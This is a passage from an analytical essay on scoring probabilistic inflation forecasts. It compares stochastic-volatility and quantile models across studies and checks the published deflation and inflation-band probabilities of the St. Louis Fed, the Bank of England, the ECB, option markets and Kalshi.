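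Multiplying an ordinary score by a weight that depends on the outcome has the same effect. The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids this because it applies its weights to thresholds and counts every quarter, including those without deflation. Selecting quarters by the forecast is also safe. For example, an evaluation can use only the quarters in which the stated chance of deflation was above 20%, because a calibrated forecaster's probabilities should match the observed frequencies in those quarters too.

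### How much evidence there is

Over twenty years of quarterly forecasts, an event with a 5% probability is expected four times in 80 outcomes. If the outcomes are independent, the standard error of its observed frequency is √(0.05 × 0.95/80), or 2.4 percentage points, and any count from one to eight would be unremarkable. If the true probability were 10%, the count would still fall in that range 59% of the time, so a forecaster who stated half the true risk would probably pass this check. Reducing the standard error to one percentage point would take 475 quarters, or almost 120 years.

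Comparing two forecasters is no easier. The usual method is the Diebold–Mariano test, which divides the average difference between their scores by its standard error. Suppose the true probability is 10%, and one forecaster always states 10% while the other always states 5%. The first has an expected advantage of 0.0025 in the Brier score, but over 80 independent quarters the standard error of the difference is 0.0034, so the worse forecaster could easily get the better score.

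Overlapping horizons reduce the evidence further. If a forecaster predicts average inflation over the next four quarters, and does so every quarter, successive outcomes share three quarters. Even if quarterly inflation rates are independent and normal, 80 such outcomes provide only as much information about the frequency of a 5% event as 34 independent ones, and the standard error of the observed frequency rises from 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points. The Diebold–Mariano test can allow for the overlap by including the correlation between neighbouring score differences in its standard error, but that correlation is hard to estimate from a short record.

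Recorded inflation can also change, because statistical offices revise some price indices. If a quarter's inflation is revised from −0.1% to +0.1%, the Brier score for a 9.1% probability of deflation falls from 0.83 to 0.01. With deflation in only four of 80 quarters, reclassifying one lowers the observed frequency from 5% to 3.75%. The CRPS would hardly change, since the outcome moved by only 0.2 percentage points.

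Lerch and colleagues used the second available estimate of each quarter's inflation as the outcome, and fitted each model only to the data available when the forecast was made. The latest figures may be more accurate, but they can include changes in definition that no forecaster could have anticipated. Using either as the outcome is defensible if the forecaster chooses before seeing which gives the better score.

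## Which models have forecast the tails better

Several teams have used past inflation data to compare stochastic-volatility models with quantile or distribution regressions, and neither type has consistently forecast better. The ranking changes with the horizon, the country, the price index and the tail. The records are also short, so luck could explain some of the differences.

### From one quarter to three years ahead

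Pfarrhofer forecast consumer price inflation in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. He fitted each model to the first 50 quarters of data and forecast one quarter, one year and three years ahead. He then added a quarter and repeated this until the end of 2020. The forecasts therefore start around 1960 for the United States, 1972 for the United Kingdom and 2002 for the euro area.

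His benchmark was the unobserved-component model with stochastic volatility. He compared it with Chan's version, in which volatility also affects the level of inflation, and with 18 variants of the quantile model, nine with a fixed scale and nine with a changing one. The table shows their scores on a CRPS that gives extra weight to both tails. The benchmark's score is 1, and lower is better.

| | One quarter | One year | Three years |
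|---|---|---|---|
| US: Chan's version | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.09 |
| US: quantile, fixed scale | 1.00 to 1.05 | 1.02 to 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.15 |
| US: quantile, changing scale | 1.07 to 1.15 | 0.95 to 1.03 | 0.88 to 0.93 |
| UK: Chan's version | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| UK: quantile, fixed scale | 1.00 to 1.08 | 0.97 to 1.03 | 1.04 to 1.05 |
| UK: quantile, changing scale | 1.00 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.08 | 0.98 to 1.04 |
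| Euro area: Chan's version | 0.96 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Euro area: quantile, fixed scale | 1.03 to 1.05 | 1.06 to 1.13 | 1.01 to 1.14 |
| Euro area: quantile, changing scale | 1.06 to 1.12 | 0.95 to 1.04 | 0.83 to 0.89 |

One quarter ahead, no quantile variant beat the benchmark on this measure, and Chan's version did slightly better than the benchmark. At three years, the changing-scale quantile models were clearly ahead in the United States and the euro area. In the United Kingdom they beat the benchmark by at most only 2%, or 5% when only the lower tail got extra weight.

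The three-year gains in the euro area came almost entirely from better forecasts of low inflation. The changing-scale models scored between 0.47 and 0.70 there for the 5% quantile, but between 0.96 and 1.06 for the 95% quantile. In the United States, forecasts of both tails improved, with scores between 0.73 and 0.79 for the 5% quantile and between 0.64 and 0.86 for the 95% quantile.

Pfarrhofer's explanation is that a model that follows recent inflation closely forecasts well for the next quarter, but one that follows it less closely does better further ahead. The benchmark's distribution also widens with the horizon and may be too wide three years out. This widening can't fully explain the result, because the fixed-scale quantile models don't widen with the horizon either, and they did no better than the benchmark. Slow adjustment seems to be the more important advantage, and it doesn't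 require skewness.

By the logarithmic score, however, the changing-scale models did worse than the benchmark at three years, by 0.09 to 0.21 in the United States and 0.03 to 0.20 in the euro area. Unlike the tail-weighted CRPS, which uses only the quantiles from 5% to 95%, the logarithmic score measures how much probability a model gives to more extreme outcomes. Pfarrhofer computed it after kernel smoothing, which leaves little probability far beyond the outermost quantiles, so a few outcomes there could account for the reversal. "Better in the tails" therefore means better around the 5% and 95% quantiles, which is close enough for a 4% inflation threshold in normal times but not for a 10% one.

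Pfarrhofer reports no significance tests for these differences. The euro-area forecasts cover about 18 years, or six separate three-year spans, so even a gain of 17% rests on little independent evidence.

### Three scenarios, four models

Pfarrhofer also used his predictive distributions to calculate the probabilities of deflation, on-target inflation and excessive inflation in the single quarter one year ahead. He did this for the benchmark, Chan's version and one quantile model for each kind of scale.

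The chance of deflation in the United States was practically zero between 1970 and 1985 and became a concern mainly in more recent years. The chance of excessive inflation neared 100% in the high-inflation periods of the 1980s in the United States and the United Kingdom, then declined, with smaller peaks before the American recession of the early 1990s, before the crisis that drove the pound out of the European exchange-rate mechanism in 1992, and just before the Great Recession. The chance of excessive inflation in the euro area was always minor.

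The chance of on-target inflation rose from the 1980s in the United States and from the 1990s in the United Kingdom. Pfarrhofer links the US rise to the Federal Reserve's campaign against inflation under Paul Volcker, and the UK rise to the Bank of England's adoption of an inflation target in 1992. He suggests that clearer communication by central banks may explain later gains. In the euro area, the quantile models gave a higher and steadier chance of on-target inflation than in the other two economies, though over a much shorter period. That chance fell slightly after each crisis as the chance of deflation rose.

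The four models mostly agreed. The changing-scale quantile model gave smoother paths, and the models differed most in the euro area.

Some of this agreement is automatic. If two models centre their forecasts on 10% with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, both will put the chance of inflation above 4% at nearly 100%, whatever the shape of their tails. Shape matters more when a threshold is within a standard deviation or two of the centre. Euro-area inflation had a median of 2%, close to the thresholds at 1% and 3% and not far from the one at 0%, which may be why the models differed more for the euro area. All four models also used only the same past inflation data, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

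### Adding predictors

Carriero and colleagues compared vector autoregressions with stochastic volatility to a quantile regression, and both kinds of model used economic data besides inflation. The quantile regression predicted inflation over the next four quarters from past inflation, unemployment, long-run expected inflation and an index of financial conditions. Inflation here is the change in the US GDP price index. The forecasts start in 1985, and each one uses the figures available at the time, except for the latest version of the financial index.

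The table gives the scores for 1985 to 2019, scaled so that quantile regression equals 1. The second model is the one with a common volatility factor, which can produce skewed forecasts.

| Inflation over the next year | Basic vector autoregression | With volatility factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 95% quantile | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| CRPS weighted to the lower tail | 0.87 | 0.96 |
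| CRPS weighted to the upper tail | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The basic model's score for the 5% quantile was barely half that of quantile regression, a statistically significant difference. Its other advantages were large but not statistically significant. Adding 2020 and 2021 changed the first two scores only slightly, to 0.55 and 0.65.

Inflation fell below quantile regression's 5% quantile 21% of the time, about four times as often as it should have. It fell below the basic vector autoregression's 5% quantile 8% of the time. The vector autoregression's upper tail was less well calibrated. Inflation should have risen above the model's 95% quantile about seven times between 1985 and 2019 but never did, so the model overstated the risk of high inflation.

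The quantile regression's problem seems to have been estimation, because it fitted the lower tail of past inflation about as well as the basic vector autoregression but forecast it much worse. When Carriero and colleagues fitted both models to the full sample of revised data and scored them on that same sample, the scores at the 5% quantile were 0.058 for quantile regression and 0.060 for the vector autoregression. In genuine forecasts, they worsened to 0.149 and 0.077. The vector autoregression's point forecasts were also more accurate, with typical errors about 10% smaller, and that alone would have improved its tail forecasts.

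Carriero and colleagues still conclude that the two approaches perform similarly, which fits their results for growth and unemployment better than those for inflation. For output growth up to 2019, the basic vector autoregression was 14% worse at the 5% quantile one quarter ahead and 2% worse a year ahead, but neither difference was significant. It was about 10% better at the 95% quantile. For unemployment, where the upper tail is the dangerous one, it was 25% worse at the 95% quantile, but this difference was not significant either.

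During the pandemic, simple quantile regression produced quantiles in an impossible order. Its growth forecast for the fourth quarter of 2020 had a 5% quantile of 13.5% and a 95% quantile of −2.1%, because extreme growth figures had just entered the equations as predictors. The vector autoregression's quantiles, −20.0% and 23.4%, were in the right order but too far apart to be much use.

Brownlees and Souza (2021) made a similar comparison for many countries in *Backtesting Global Growth-at-Risk*. Their volatility models were simple autoregressions with GARCH errors, in which the variance depends on the size of recent surprises. According to Carriero and colleagues, these models forecast the risks to output growth better than quantile regression did. This result supports volatility models in general, but it concerns growth, whose dangerous tail is the lower one, and is not direct evidence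 about inflation.

The widest comparison is in *Risk in a Data-Rich Model*, where Caldara and colleagues tested their factor model against separate quantile regressions for 116 monthly US series. They scored forecasts of the tail that matters most for each kind of series, which for inflation was the upper tail a year ahead. The factor model scored better for 22 of the 24 inflation series, and most of those differences were significant. It also scored better for 26 of the 32 financial series, but the two approaches were about even for growth.

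Caldara and colleagues calculated these scores on the same data they used to fit the models. They report broadly similar rankings for four representative series in out-of-sample forecasts from 2007 to 2019, a period without a surge in inflation. The factor model used all 116 series, while each quantile regression used only the latest value of its own series and an index of financial conditions, so some of the factor model's advantage may come from the extra data.

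The factor model's upper tails were reasonably well calibrated, with 17 of the 24 inflation series passing the check. In the other seven, inflation landed in the tail less often than the model implied. Like the vector autoregression, the factor model tended to overestimate the risk of high inflation.

### Calm quarters and crises

Wang and colleagues are the only team here whose genuine forecasts cover the whole surge in inflation after the pandemic. They used seven models to forecast US headline and core inflation one to four quarters ahead from 2000 to 2024. They scored the 24 quarters of 2008 to 2010 and 2020 to 2022 as a separate group, which they call recession periods, although the second period includes the surge.

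In those crisis quarters, the unobserved-component model with stochastic volatility forecast the upper tail of headline inflation much better than the distribution regression with changing coefficients. Its score for the 95% quantile was 30% to 51% lower, depending on the horizon. The distribution regression forecast the lower tail better, with a score for the 5% quantile that was 12% to 25% lower.

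Wang and colleagues singled out these periods because inflation had been extreme, and selecting quarters by their outcomes favours models that exaggerate risks. The next table, which covers headline inflation one quarter ahead, therefore also combines the two periods, weighting them by their number of quarters (24 and 76).

| | Stochastic volatility | Distribution regression |
|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile, crisis quarters | 0.77 | 0.65 |
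| 5% quantile, other quarters | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| 5% quantile, all quarters | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 95% quantile, crisis quarters | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 95% quantile, other quarters | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 95% quantile, all quarters | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Each model still leads in the tail it forecasts better, but the lead shrinks to about 9%. Two or three quarters ahead, the combined scores for the upper tail are almost equal. Four quarters ahead, stochastic volatility leads by about 22%, because distribution regression did very badly in the crises at that horizon.

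The upper-tail result reverses for core inflation. In the crisis quarters, distribution regression beat stochastic volatility at the 95% quantile at horizons of one to three quarters, and a quantile regression with changing coefficients did so at all four horizons. In the other quarters, stochastic volatility had the best CRPS at every horizon. It would be unwise to choose a model for core inflation based on its record with headline inflation, or vice versa.

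A model's family is also a poor guide to its accuracy. The worst model overall was another stochastic-volatility model, a regression on all the predictors with changing coefficients. Its CRPS for headline inflation in normal times was about twice that of the unobserved-component model. An ordinary linear regression with constant variance came within about 2.5% of the best score at every horizon in those quarters, but fell well behind at longer horizons in the crises. The first estimation sample had only 72 quarters, and there were about 100 to forecast, so the number of coefficients may matter as much as the treatment of the tails.

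Wang and colleagues also applied five tests to the PITs, three for uniformity and two for independence. For headline inflation, only the unobserved-component model and the distribution regression with changing coefficients passed all five tests at both one and four quarters ahead. The constant-coefficient quantile and distribution regressions each failed at least one uniformity test at each horizon.

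For core inflation, the unobserved-component model passed every test of uniformity but failed one of independence at both horizons. The test it failed concerns the variance of the PITs, so its surprises tended to come in clusters that it had not fully anticipated. Distribution regression failed the same test at four quarters. The quantile regression with changing coefficients was the only model to pass everything, though narrowly at the longer horizon. (A failure of independence is less serious at four quarters, where the forecasts overlap.)

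Kobayashi and colleagues compared only quantile models, so their results can't help to choose between the model families. Over 23 quarters from 2014 to 2019, their combined forecast of US inflation one quarter ahead usually had the best overall and upper-tail scores. In the lower tail, three of its four component models scored about the same as the combination.

### Does the forecast need to be skewed?

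The central disagreement is whether a moving mean and variance are enough, or whether inflation forecasts also need skewness.

Quantile regression can forecast the tails worse than other models even when risks are skewed, because the noise in its estimates can outweigh the benefit of its flexibility. Its poor results are therefore not good evidence that risks aren't skewed. Carriero and colleagues showed this in a simulation. They generated artificial data with strongly skewed risks by making bad shocks to output coincide with increases in volatility. The basic vector autoregression still forecast the tails at least as well as quantile regression did, and the version that could produce skewed forecasts beat both.

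A fairer test compares two stochastic-volatility models that differ mainly in whether they can produce skewness. On actual inflation data, the skewed vector autoregression forecast the 5% quantile worse than the basic one and the 95% quantile no better. Carriero and colleagues take results like these as suggestive evidence that skewness is not a strong, regular feature of the forecasts, though they don't claim it is absent.

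Chan's model, which links volatility to the level of inflation, provides some contrary evidence. One quarter ahead in the United States, its score (lower is better) was 0.83 times the benchmark's at the 95% quantile and 1.04 times at the 5% quantile. This is consistent with the link helping to capture upside risk, but the link also changes the mean forecast. Three years ahead, the model did worse than the benchmark in both tails.

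Pfarrhofer attributes part of his three-year gains to skewness and fat tails, because the changing-scale quantile models often had both. I would put less weight on this explanation, since those models also adjust more slowly and his comparison can't separate the two effects. The extra flexibility brought hardly any gain in the United Kingdom.

There is also a statistical reason why the contests have not settled which models forecast the tails better. Suppose inflation follows the upward-skewed distribution from the first table of scenarios in every quarter, and a forecaster uses a normal distribution with the same mean (2.8%) and standard deviation (1.54 points).

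| | Below 0% | 1% to 3% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed distribution (the truth) | 1.5% | 48.3% | 21.2% |
| Normal, same mean and variance | 3.4% | 43.1% | 21.7% |

The normal forecast gives deflation more than twice its true probability, but its probability of excessive inflation is almost exactly right. Over 140 independent quarters, about the length of the comparison by Carriero and colleagues, the true forecast's expected advantage in Brier score would be smaller than its standard error for both deflation and the target band.

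A wrong variance is easier to detect than wrong skewness. If inflation had a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a forecaster used the right mean but a standard deviation of 1 point, the expected difference in the Brier score for deflation would be more than twice its standard error over the same period. Forecast comparisons can therefore favor a model with the right variance while providing almost no evidence about its skewness.

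This makes a model with changing means and variances the sensible starting point, especially for forecasts of the next few quarters. Skewness is worth adding when there is a specific reason to expect it, such as an energy shock that can push prices up much further than down. Even then, twenty or thirty years of data are unlikely to confirm the choice.

### Scores for the scenarios themselves

None of the four main comparisons scores the probabilities of deflation, on-target inflation and excessive inflation. Pfarrhofer plots these probabilities for each model but scores only quantiles and whole distributions. Wang and colleagues model threshold probabilities directly but compare the models by point errors, quantile scores, the CRPS and PITs. The papers by Carriero and colleagues and by Caldara and colleagues use quantile scores, weighted CRPS and how often outcomes fall beyond the outer quantiles.

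*Are Macroeconomic Variables Useful for Forecasting the Distribution of U.S. Inflation?* (Manzan and Zerom, 2013) includes forecasts of the likelihood of deflation. Pfarrhofer lists it among the papers suggesting that modelling the quantiles of inflation directly can improve accuracy. But accurate quantile forecasts don't guarantee accurate forecasts of the likelihood of deflation.

How useful a quantile score is for judging deflation forecasts depends on where the quantile lies. When inflation is centred on 2% with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the 5% quantile is about −0.5%, so the score there is a good guide to how well a model forecasts deflation. When inflation is centred on 8% with the same standard deviation, the 5% quantile is about 5.5%, too high for the score to be useful for this purpose. Pfarrhofer found practically no risk of deflation in the United States from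 1970 to 1985, about a quarter of his forecast period. Part of a model's good lower-tail score could come from those years, and the model could still be poor at forecasting deflation.

The CRPS can't replace separate scores for each scenario, because thresholds below zero usually contribute little to it. Calculating those scores would take little extra work, since Pfarrhofer already had each model's three probabilities for every quarter and the outcomes to compare them with. An average Brier score for each scenario and model, with a count of how often each scenario occurred, would show whether the smoother probabilities from his changing-scale quantile model were more accurate or only slower to react.

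## How published inflation probabilities have turned out

Researchers seldom check the scenario probabilities from their own models against actual inflation, but institutions have published similar probabilities for about thirty years, and the outcomes are now known for many of them. Some early forecasts included only a judgment of the risk, without a probability.

### The deflation scare of 2002

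In 2002 many policymakers feared worldwide deflation. Kilian and Manganelli used their risk measures and data up to September of that year to forecast the risk of deflation in the United States, Germany and Japan up to two years ahead. They concluded that only Japan faced a substantial risk.

They were right. In 2003 consumer prices rose by 2.3% in the United States and about 1% in Germany, and fell slightly in Japan. But deflation is rare and tends to persist, so a forecaster who expected it only where it already existed would have reached the same conclusion. The Federal Reserve also cut its interest rate to 1% in June 2003, partly to guard against deflation, and nobody knows how prices would have changed without the cut.

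Kilian and Manganelli also made forecasts for earlier years, using only the data available at the time, and found that these forecasts helped explain why the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 1984, 1988 and 1994. This suggests that their measures tracked the Federal Reserve's worries, but it doesn't show that the probabilities were accurate.

### Four bands from 104 series

Every month, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the probabilities that inflation over the next twelve months will be below 0%, from 0% to 1.5%, from 1.5% to 2.5%, and above 2.5%. It measures inflation with the price index for personal consumption expenditures (PCE), which the Federal Reserve uses for its 2% target.

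Laura Jackson, Kevin Kliesen and Michael Owyang developed the method in *A Measure of Price Pressures* (2015). They sorted 104 data series into nine groups, such as commodity prices, labour-market indicators and inflation expectations. They then reduced each group to one factor, a series that captures what the group's members have in common. If a dozen commodity prices usually rise and fall together, one factor keeps most of the information and needs one coefficient instead of twelve. The nine factors enter an ordered probit, in which three cut-offs divide a single index into the four bands.

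Jackson and colleagues report that a forecasting model with these factors significantly outperformed a random walk and a model using only past values. That result is about the forecasting model, so it doesn't show that the ordered probit's probabilities are calibrated.

The measure's early readings came when inflation was very low. In October 2015 the St. Louis Fed put the chance of inflation above 2.5% at zero. At about the same time, the FRED Blog's *Four shades of inflation risk* described the risk of deflation as moderate but higher than at any time outside the financial crisis. Inflation over the following year was about 1.5%, so neither deflation nor inflation above 2.5% occurred.

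The blog Market Monetarist, in *St. Louis Fed*, objected that nobody can give anything a probability of zero. The model is a probit, which can't produce an exact zero, so the figure must have been rounded. The St. Louis Fed's data service prints five decimals, so a printed zero means a chance of less than one in 200,000. The bank's *Deflation Probability* was 0.00000 in November 2026. If the model gave that reading every month and was right, deflation would follow less than once in 16,000 years of monthly forecasts. The series starts in 1990, so it is far too short to test such a claim.

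Iqbal and Silvia, like the bank, were using an ordered probit in 2015. They put the chance of "deflationary pressure" at 60% in the United States, 72% in Japan and 56% in the eurozone. By the end of that year, American inflation was below their 1.5% threshold on both main consumer price indices, though prices were still rising.

### Scoring the readings

The next table compares six readings of the St. Louis measure with the change in the Bureau of Economic Analysis's index over the following twelve months. The logarithmic score treats each row as a yes-or-no event.

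| Reading | Event | Stated chance | PCE inflation | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011 | Below 0% | 2.7% | About 1.5% | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| October 2015 | Above 2.5% | 0% | About 1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| February 2021 | Below 0% | 0.04% | Over 6% | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| Early 2021 | Above 2.5% | 61% | Over 6% | 0.152 | 0.49 |
| April 2023 | 1.5% to 2.5% | 30% | 2.7% | 0.089 | 0.35 |
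| April 2024 | 1.5% to 2.5% | 0.25% | 2.1% | 0.995 | 5.99 |

The first row is a retrospective estimate, not a genuine forecast, because the measure didn't exist until 2015. It comes from figures in the St. Louis Fed's historical series that rise from 0.4% in August 2011 to 2.7% in November. The February 2021 reading comes from a blog, EconomicGreenfield (2021).

The 61% probability comes from Kliesen (2021), *Two Percent Inflation Over the Next Year*. It was a useful warning, and more accurate than a forecast of 50% would have been. But the top band has no upper limit, so without a second threshold at 4% or 5%, we can't tell whether the model assigned much probability to inflation as high as 6%.

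The last two readings come from *Inflation Between 1.5 and 2.5 Percent*, a page on the financial-data site GuruFocus. In April 2024 the chance of inflation between 1.5% and 2.5% was 0.25%, and inflation turned out to be in that range. This row accounts for almost nine tenths of the table's total logarithmic score.

A constant forecast of 38%, the band's long-term average probability, would have had a Brier score of 0.38 and a logarithmic score of 0.97 for April 2024. The outcome was about 150 times as likely under that forecast as under the model's. For April 2023, the constant forecast would have scored 0.14 and 0.48, slightly worse than the model.

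The 0.25% probability should have looked suspicious at the time. Nearly all the remaining probability must have been in the top band, which puts the centre of the distribution about 2.8 standard deviations above 2.5%. If the forecast was roughly normal with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, its mean was about 3.9%. A forecaster could have expected inflation, then about 2.7%, to rise by more than a percentage point, but could hardly have been so confident that it would.

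The bank's definition leaves some doubt about which outcome to use. Its essay on the measure, which Market Monetarist reproduces, refers to inflation "on average" over the next twelve months. If that means the average of the twelve successive annual rates, the outcome for April 2024 was about 2.4%, still inside the band but close to its edge. That reading helps explain why the model's forecast was so confident, but it also makes the error harder to excuse, because about 46% of the average is known in advance. The annual rate one month from now depends on eleven months of price changes that have already happened, the rate two months from now on ten, and so on.

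One bad miss doesn't prove that the measure is badly calibrated, and the six readings are the ones somebody happened to quote or copy, not a random sample. A proper test would score every monthly reading since 2015, as the bank first published it, and allow for the overlap between neighbouring twelve-month periods. Even that test would cover only about eleven separate years of outcomes.

The measure's input data have also changed. The St. Louis Fed's *Price Pressures Measure*, the series for the top band, lists several replacements. The largest came on 26 June 2026, after a family of commodity price indices ended and the bank replaced six of them and dropped a seventh. Some of the substitutes are not close matches. For example, an index of precious metals replaced one for raw industrial materials.

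The probability of inflation above 2.5% rose from 81.3% in May 2026 to 99.996% in June. In a simple probit, the index would have risen from 0.9 to 3.9 standard deviations above the highest cut-off. Oil and gas prices fell sharply after the middle of June, so energy is not an obvious explanation, and much of the jump may come from the new inputs. Someone who follows the probability from month to month can't tell whether it moved because the economy changed or because the data did.

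In October 2026 the published probabilities were 99.96% for inflation above 2.5%, 0.04% for inflation between 1.5% and 2.5%, and zero for the band below that. The outcome will be known in late 2027. Inflation above 2.5% would give the forecast an almost perfect logarithmic score. If inflation is between 1.5% and 2.5%, the score will be 7.9, worse than the one for April 2024.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

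The Bank of England's fan charts have a longer record. Wallis found that the early charts were too wide a year ahead, as inflation stayed closer to the centre than the Bank had allowed for. Galbraith and van Norden tested single-event probabilities from the charts in *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, and their results added to the doubts about calibration. The Bank's growth forecasts had little or no ability to predict periods of low growth beyond the current quarter, partly because statisticians later revised the growth figures.

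The opposite fault appeared from 2021 to 2023. In May 2021 the Bank's central forecast for inflation in late 2022 was close to 2%, but inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, far outside the fan. The misses continued for many quarters, but they had common causes, such as the rise in energy prices, so they are closer to one failure than to eight or ten separate ones.

If the width of the fans comes mainly from past errors, one would expect them to be too wide in some periods and too narrow in others. Forecasters in the late 1990s were looking back on a turbulent period, and those in 2021 on a calm one. Adrian and colleagues describe the same weakness in the Federal Reserve's intervals, which widen only after shocks have appeared in the data and can't respond to current signs of risk, such as strained financial markets. The Bank's committee could widen or skew its fans by judgment, but in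 2021 it would have had to foresee a surge that few people expected.

In his 2024 review of the Bank's forecasting, Bernanke argued for narrative scenarios because he found the fan charts difficult to interpret and communicate. That criticism would stand even if the fans had done well in 2022, since a perfectly calibrated fan can still be hard to read. Opinion on how to communicate uncertainty to the public remains divided, and a review for the Federal Reserve's 2025 strategy assessment, which Adrian and colleagues cite, found no clear set of best practices.

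The three scenarios that replaced the Bank's baseline in April 2026 may be easier to discuss than a fan chart, but a scenario without a probability can't be scored, because its not happening is consistent with any probability below 100%. If the Bank stopped publishing distributions altogether, nobody could repeat the tests of Wallis or of Galbraith and van Norden on its new forecasts.

### Forecasters' histograms

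The ECB asks professional forecasters for a point forecast and, separately, for the probability of each of several ranges of inflation. The answers form a histogram, and the probability of a band is the sum of the ranges inside it. Suppose a forecaster answers as follows:

| Below 1% | 1.0% to 1.4% | 1.5% to 1.9% | 2.0% to 2.4% | 2.5% to 2.9% | 3.0% to 3.4% | 3.5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
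| 5% | 10% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 7% | 3% |

The chance of inflation from 1.0% to 2.9% is 85%. The chance of inflation above 4% is between zero and 3%, depending on the assumed tail, because 4% is beyond the last quantile.

The ECB publishes the average of the individual histograms. This average is wider than a typical forecaster's distribution, because its variance equals the average individual variance plus the variance of the individual means. For example, two forecasters might both have normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.5, one centred on 1.5% and the other on 2.5%. The first would put the chance of inflation above 3% at 0.1% and the second at 15.9%, so the average is 8%. Neither forecaster would give a probability of 8%, but it may still be the better forecast, since it allows for either of them being wrong about the centre.

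Kenny, Kostka and Masera studied individual forecasters' histograms from the ECB survey and found clear signs of overconfidence, including frequent outcomes in ranges to which the forecasters had given no probability. Averaging the histograms makes such ranges less common, because a range gets some probability if even one respondent thinks it possible.

The ECB survey's forecasts for 2026 show how much the width matters. In the first quarter, respondents expected inflation to average 1.8% in 2026. By the third quarter, after a war in the Middle East had raised energy prices, they expected 2.7%. In the fourth quarter, they expected 3.0% in 2026, 2.6% in 2027 and 2.0% in 2028, according to the Austrian news report *EZB hebt Inflationsprognose auf 3,0 Prozent an* (trend, 2026).

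If inflation ends 2026 at 3.0%, the first forecast will have been 1.2 percentage points too low. Under a normal distribution centred on 1.8% with a standard deviation of 0.5, the chance of inflation of 3.0% or more was only 0.8%. With a standard deviation of 1, it was 11.5%. A forecaster who had used 0.5 would have good reason to reconsider how they set their probabilities, while one who had used 1 could put the error down to ordinary bad luck.

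In the July survey, 43% of respondents saw upside risks to their inflation forecasts for 2026 and 40% saw balanced risks. For 2027, 59% saw balanced risks. Three months later, the average forecast had risen by 0.3 percentage points for 2026 and 0.4 for 2027. The increase for 2026 matched the most common view of the risks, but the larger increase was for 2027, when most respondents had seen balanced risks.

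### Probabilities from option prices

Financial markets produce inflation probabilities every day, without a questionnaire. An inflation cap pays out when inflation ends above a stated level, called the strike, and the payout grows with the gap. A floor does the same when inflation ends below its strike.

Suppose a cap pays one euro for each percentage point of inflation above its strike, and ignore interest. The cap with a strike of 4% costs 10 cents, and the one with a strike of 4.1% costs 9.2 cents. An investor who buys the first and sells the second spends 0.8 cents and receives 10 cents if inflation ends above 4.1%, nothing if it ends below 4%, and something in between otherwise. This is a fair bet if the chance of receiving the 10 cents is about 8%. Repeating the calculation for every pair of neighbouring strikes gives a whole probability distribution for inflation.

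The result is a risk-neutral distribution, meaning the one that would make all these prices fair bets for investors who didn't mind risk. Real investors do mind. They will overpay for a contract that pays out in bad times, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than their expected loss. The risk-neutral probability q of an outcome is therefore its actual probability p multiplied by m, the value that investors place on an extra euro if that outcome occurs, and rescaled so that the total is 1:

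q = p × m / (sum of p × m over all outcomes)

An invented example shows the effect:

| | Below 0% | 0% to 4% | Above 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability | 5% | 85% | 10% |
| Relative value of an extra euro | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Risk-neutral probability | 9.9% | 75.4% | 14.8% |

The market-implied probability of deflation is almost twice the actual one, even though no investor has made a mistake. A rise in the market-implied probability from 9.9% to 15% could mean that deflation has become more likely or that investors have become more afraid of it. Distinguishing between these explanations by comparing the probabilities with outcomes would require a very long record.

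In the ECB working paper *Understanding inflation*, Garcia, Gimeno and colleagues (2026) estimated predictive distributions of inflation for the euro area from 2009 to 2026. They summarise each one by its balance of risks, the probability of inflation above the ECB's target minus the probability of inflation below it. While inflation was low from 2013 to 2021, this balance shifted downwards at every horizon, including the average from five to ten years ahead. It rose sharply from 2022, but the risk of lasting high inflation stayed limited at the longest horizon.

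Investors may have trusted the ECB to bring inflation back down, but long-term inflation risks were also more closely related to financial conditions, such as credit spreads, than short-term ones were. Garcia and colleagues suggest that these conditions may affect the price of insurance as well as expected inflation. There are still too few outcomes to settle the question, because for forecasts of average inflation from five to ten years ahead, a record that starts in 2009 contains only two separate completed periods, 2014 to 2019 and 2019 to 2024.

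Shorter horizons offer a little more evidence. Prices of the options that Banerjee and colleagues examined implied a 15% to 20% chance of deflation in the euro area in 2015 and 2016. Annual inflation fell just below zero in several months of those years, so the probabilities don't look obviously too high, even though they include a premium for insurance against deflation.

### Bets on the next release

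Probabilities from prediction markets can be checked sooner. On Kalshi, an American exchange, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if, for example, monthly consumer price inflation exceeds 0.3%. If the contracts for inflation above 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4% cost 60, 35 and 12 cents, the prices imply a 25% chance of inflation above 0.2% and up to 0.3%, and a 23% chance of inflation above 0.3% and up to 0.4%. When quotes are old, a contract for a higher threshold can cost more than one for a lower threshold, which implies a negative probability. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (Angelini, 2026) sets any negative probabilities to zero and rescales the rest.

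He studied the markets from 30 days to one hour before each release. Their average forecast of headline inflation had a typical error of 0.17 percentage points, about half the error from assuming that the previous month's rate would continue. The tails were more informative than the average. After inflation came in 0.1 points above economists' forecasts, traders raised the probability of a monthly rate above 0.3% at the next release by about 4.7 points, while the market's average forecast stayed close to the economists' new one. High probabilities also tended to come before high inflation.

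That last result is evidence of resolution, but it doesn't show that events priced at 30 cents happen 30% of the time. Fees, thin trading and traders' attitudes to risk can all distort the prices. The sample's 522 distributions cover only 46 headline and 39 core releases, because Angelini observed each release on several dates. With twelve releases a year, though, the record will grow much faster than one built on year-ahead forecasts.
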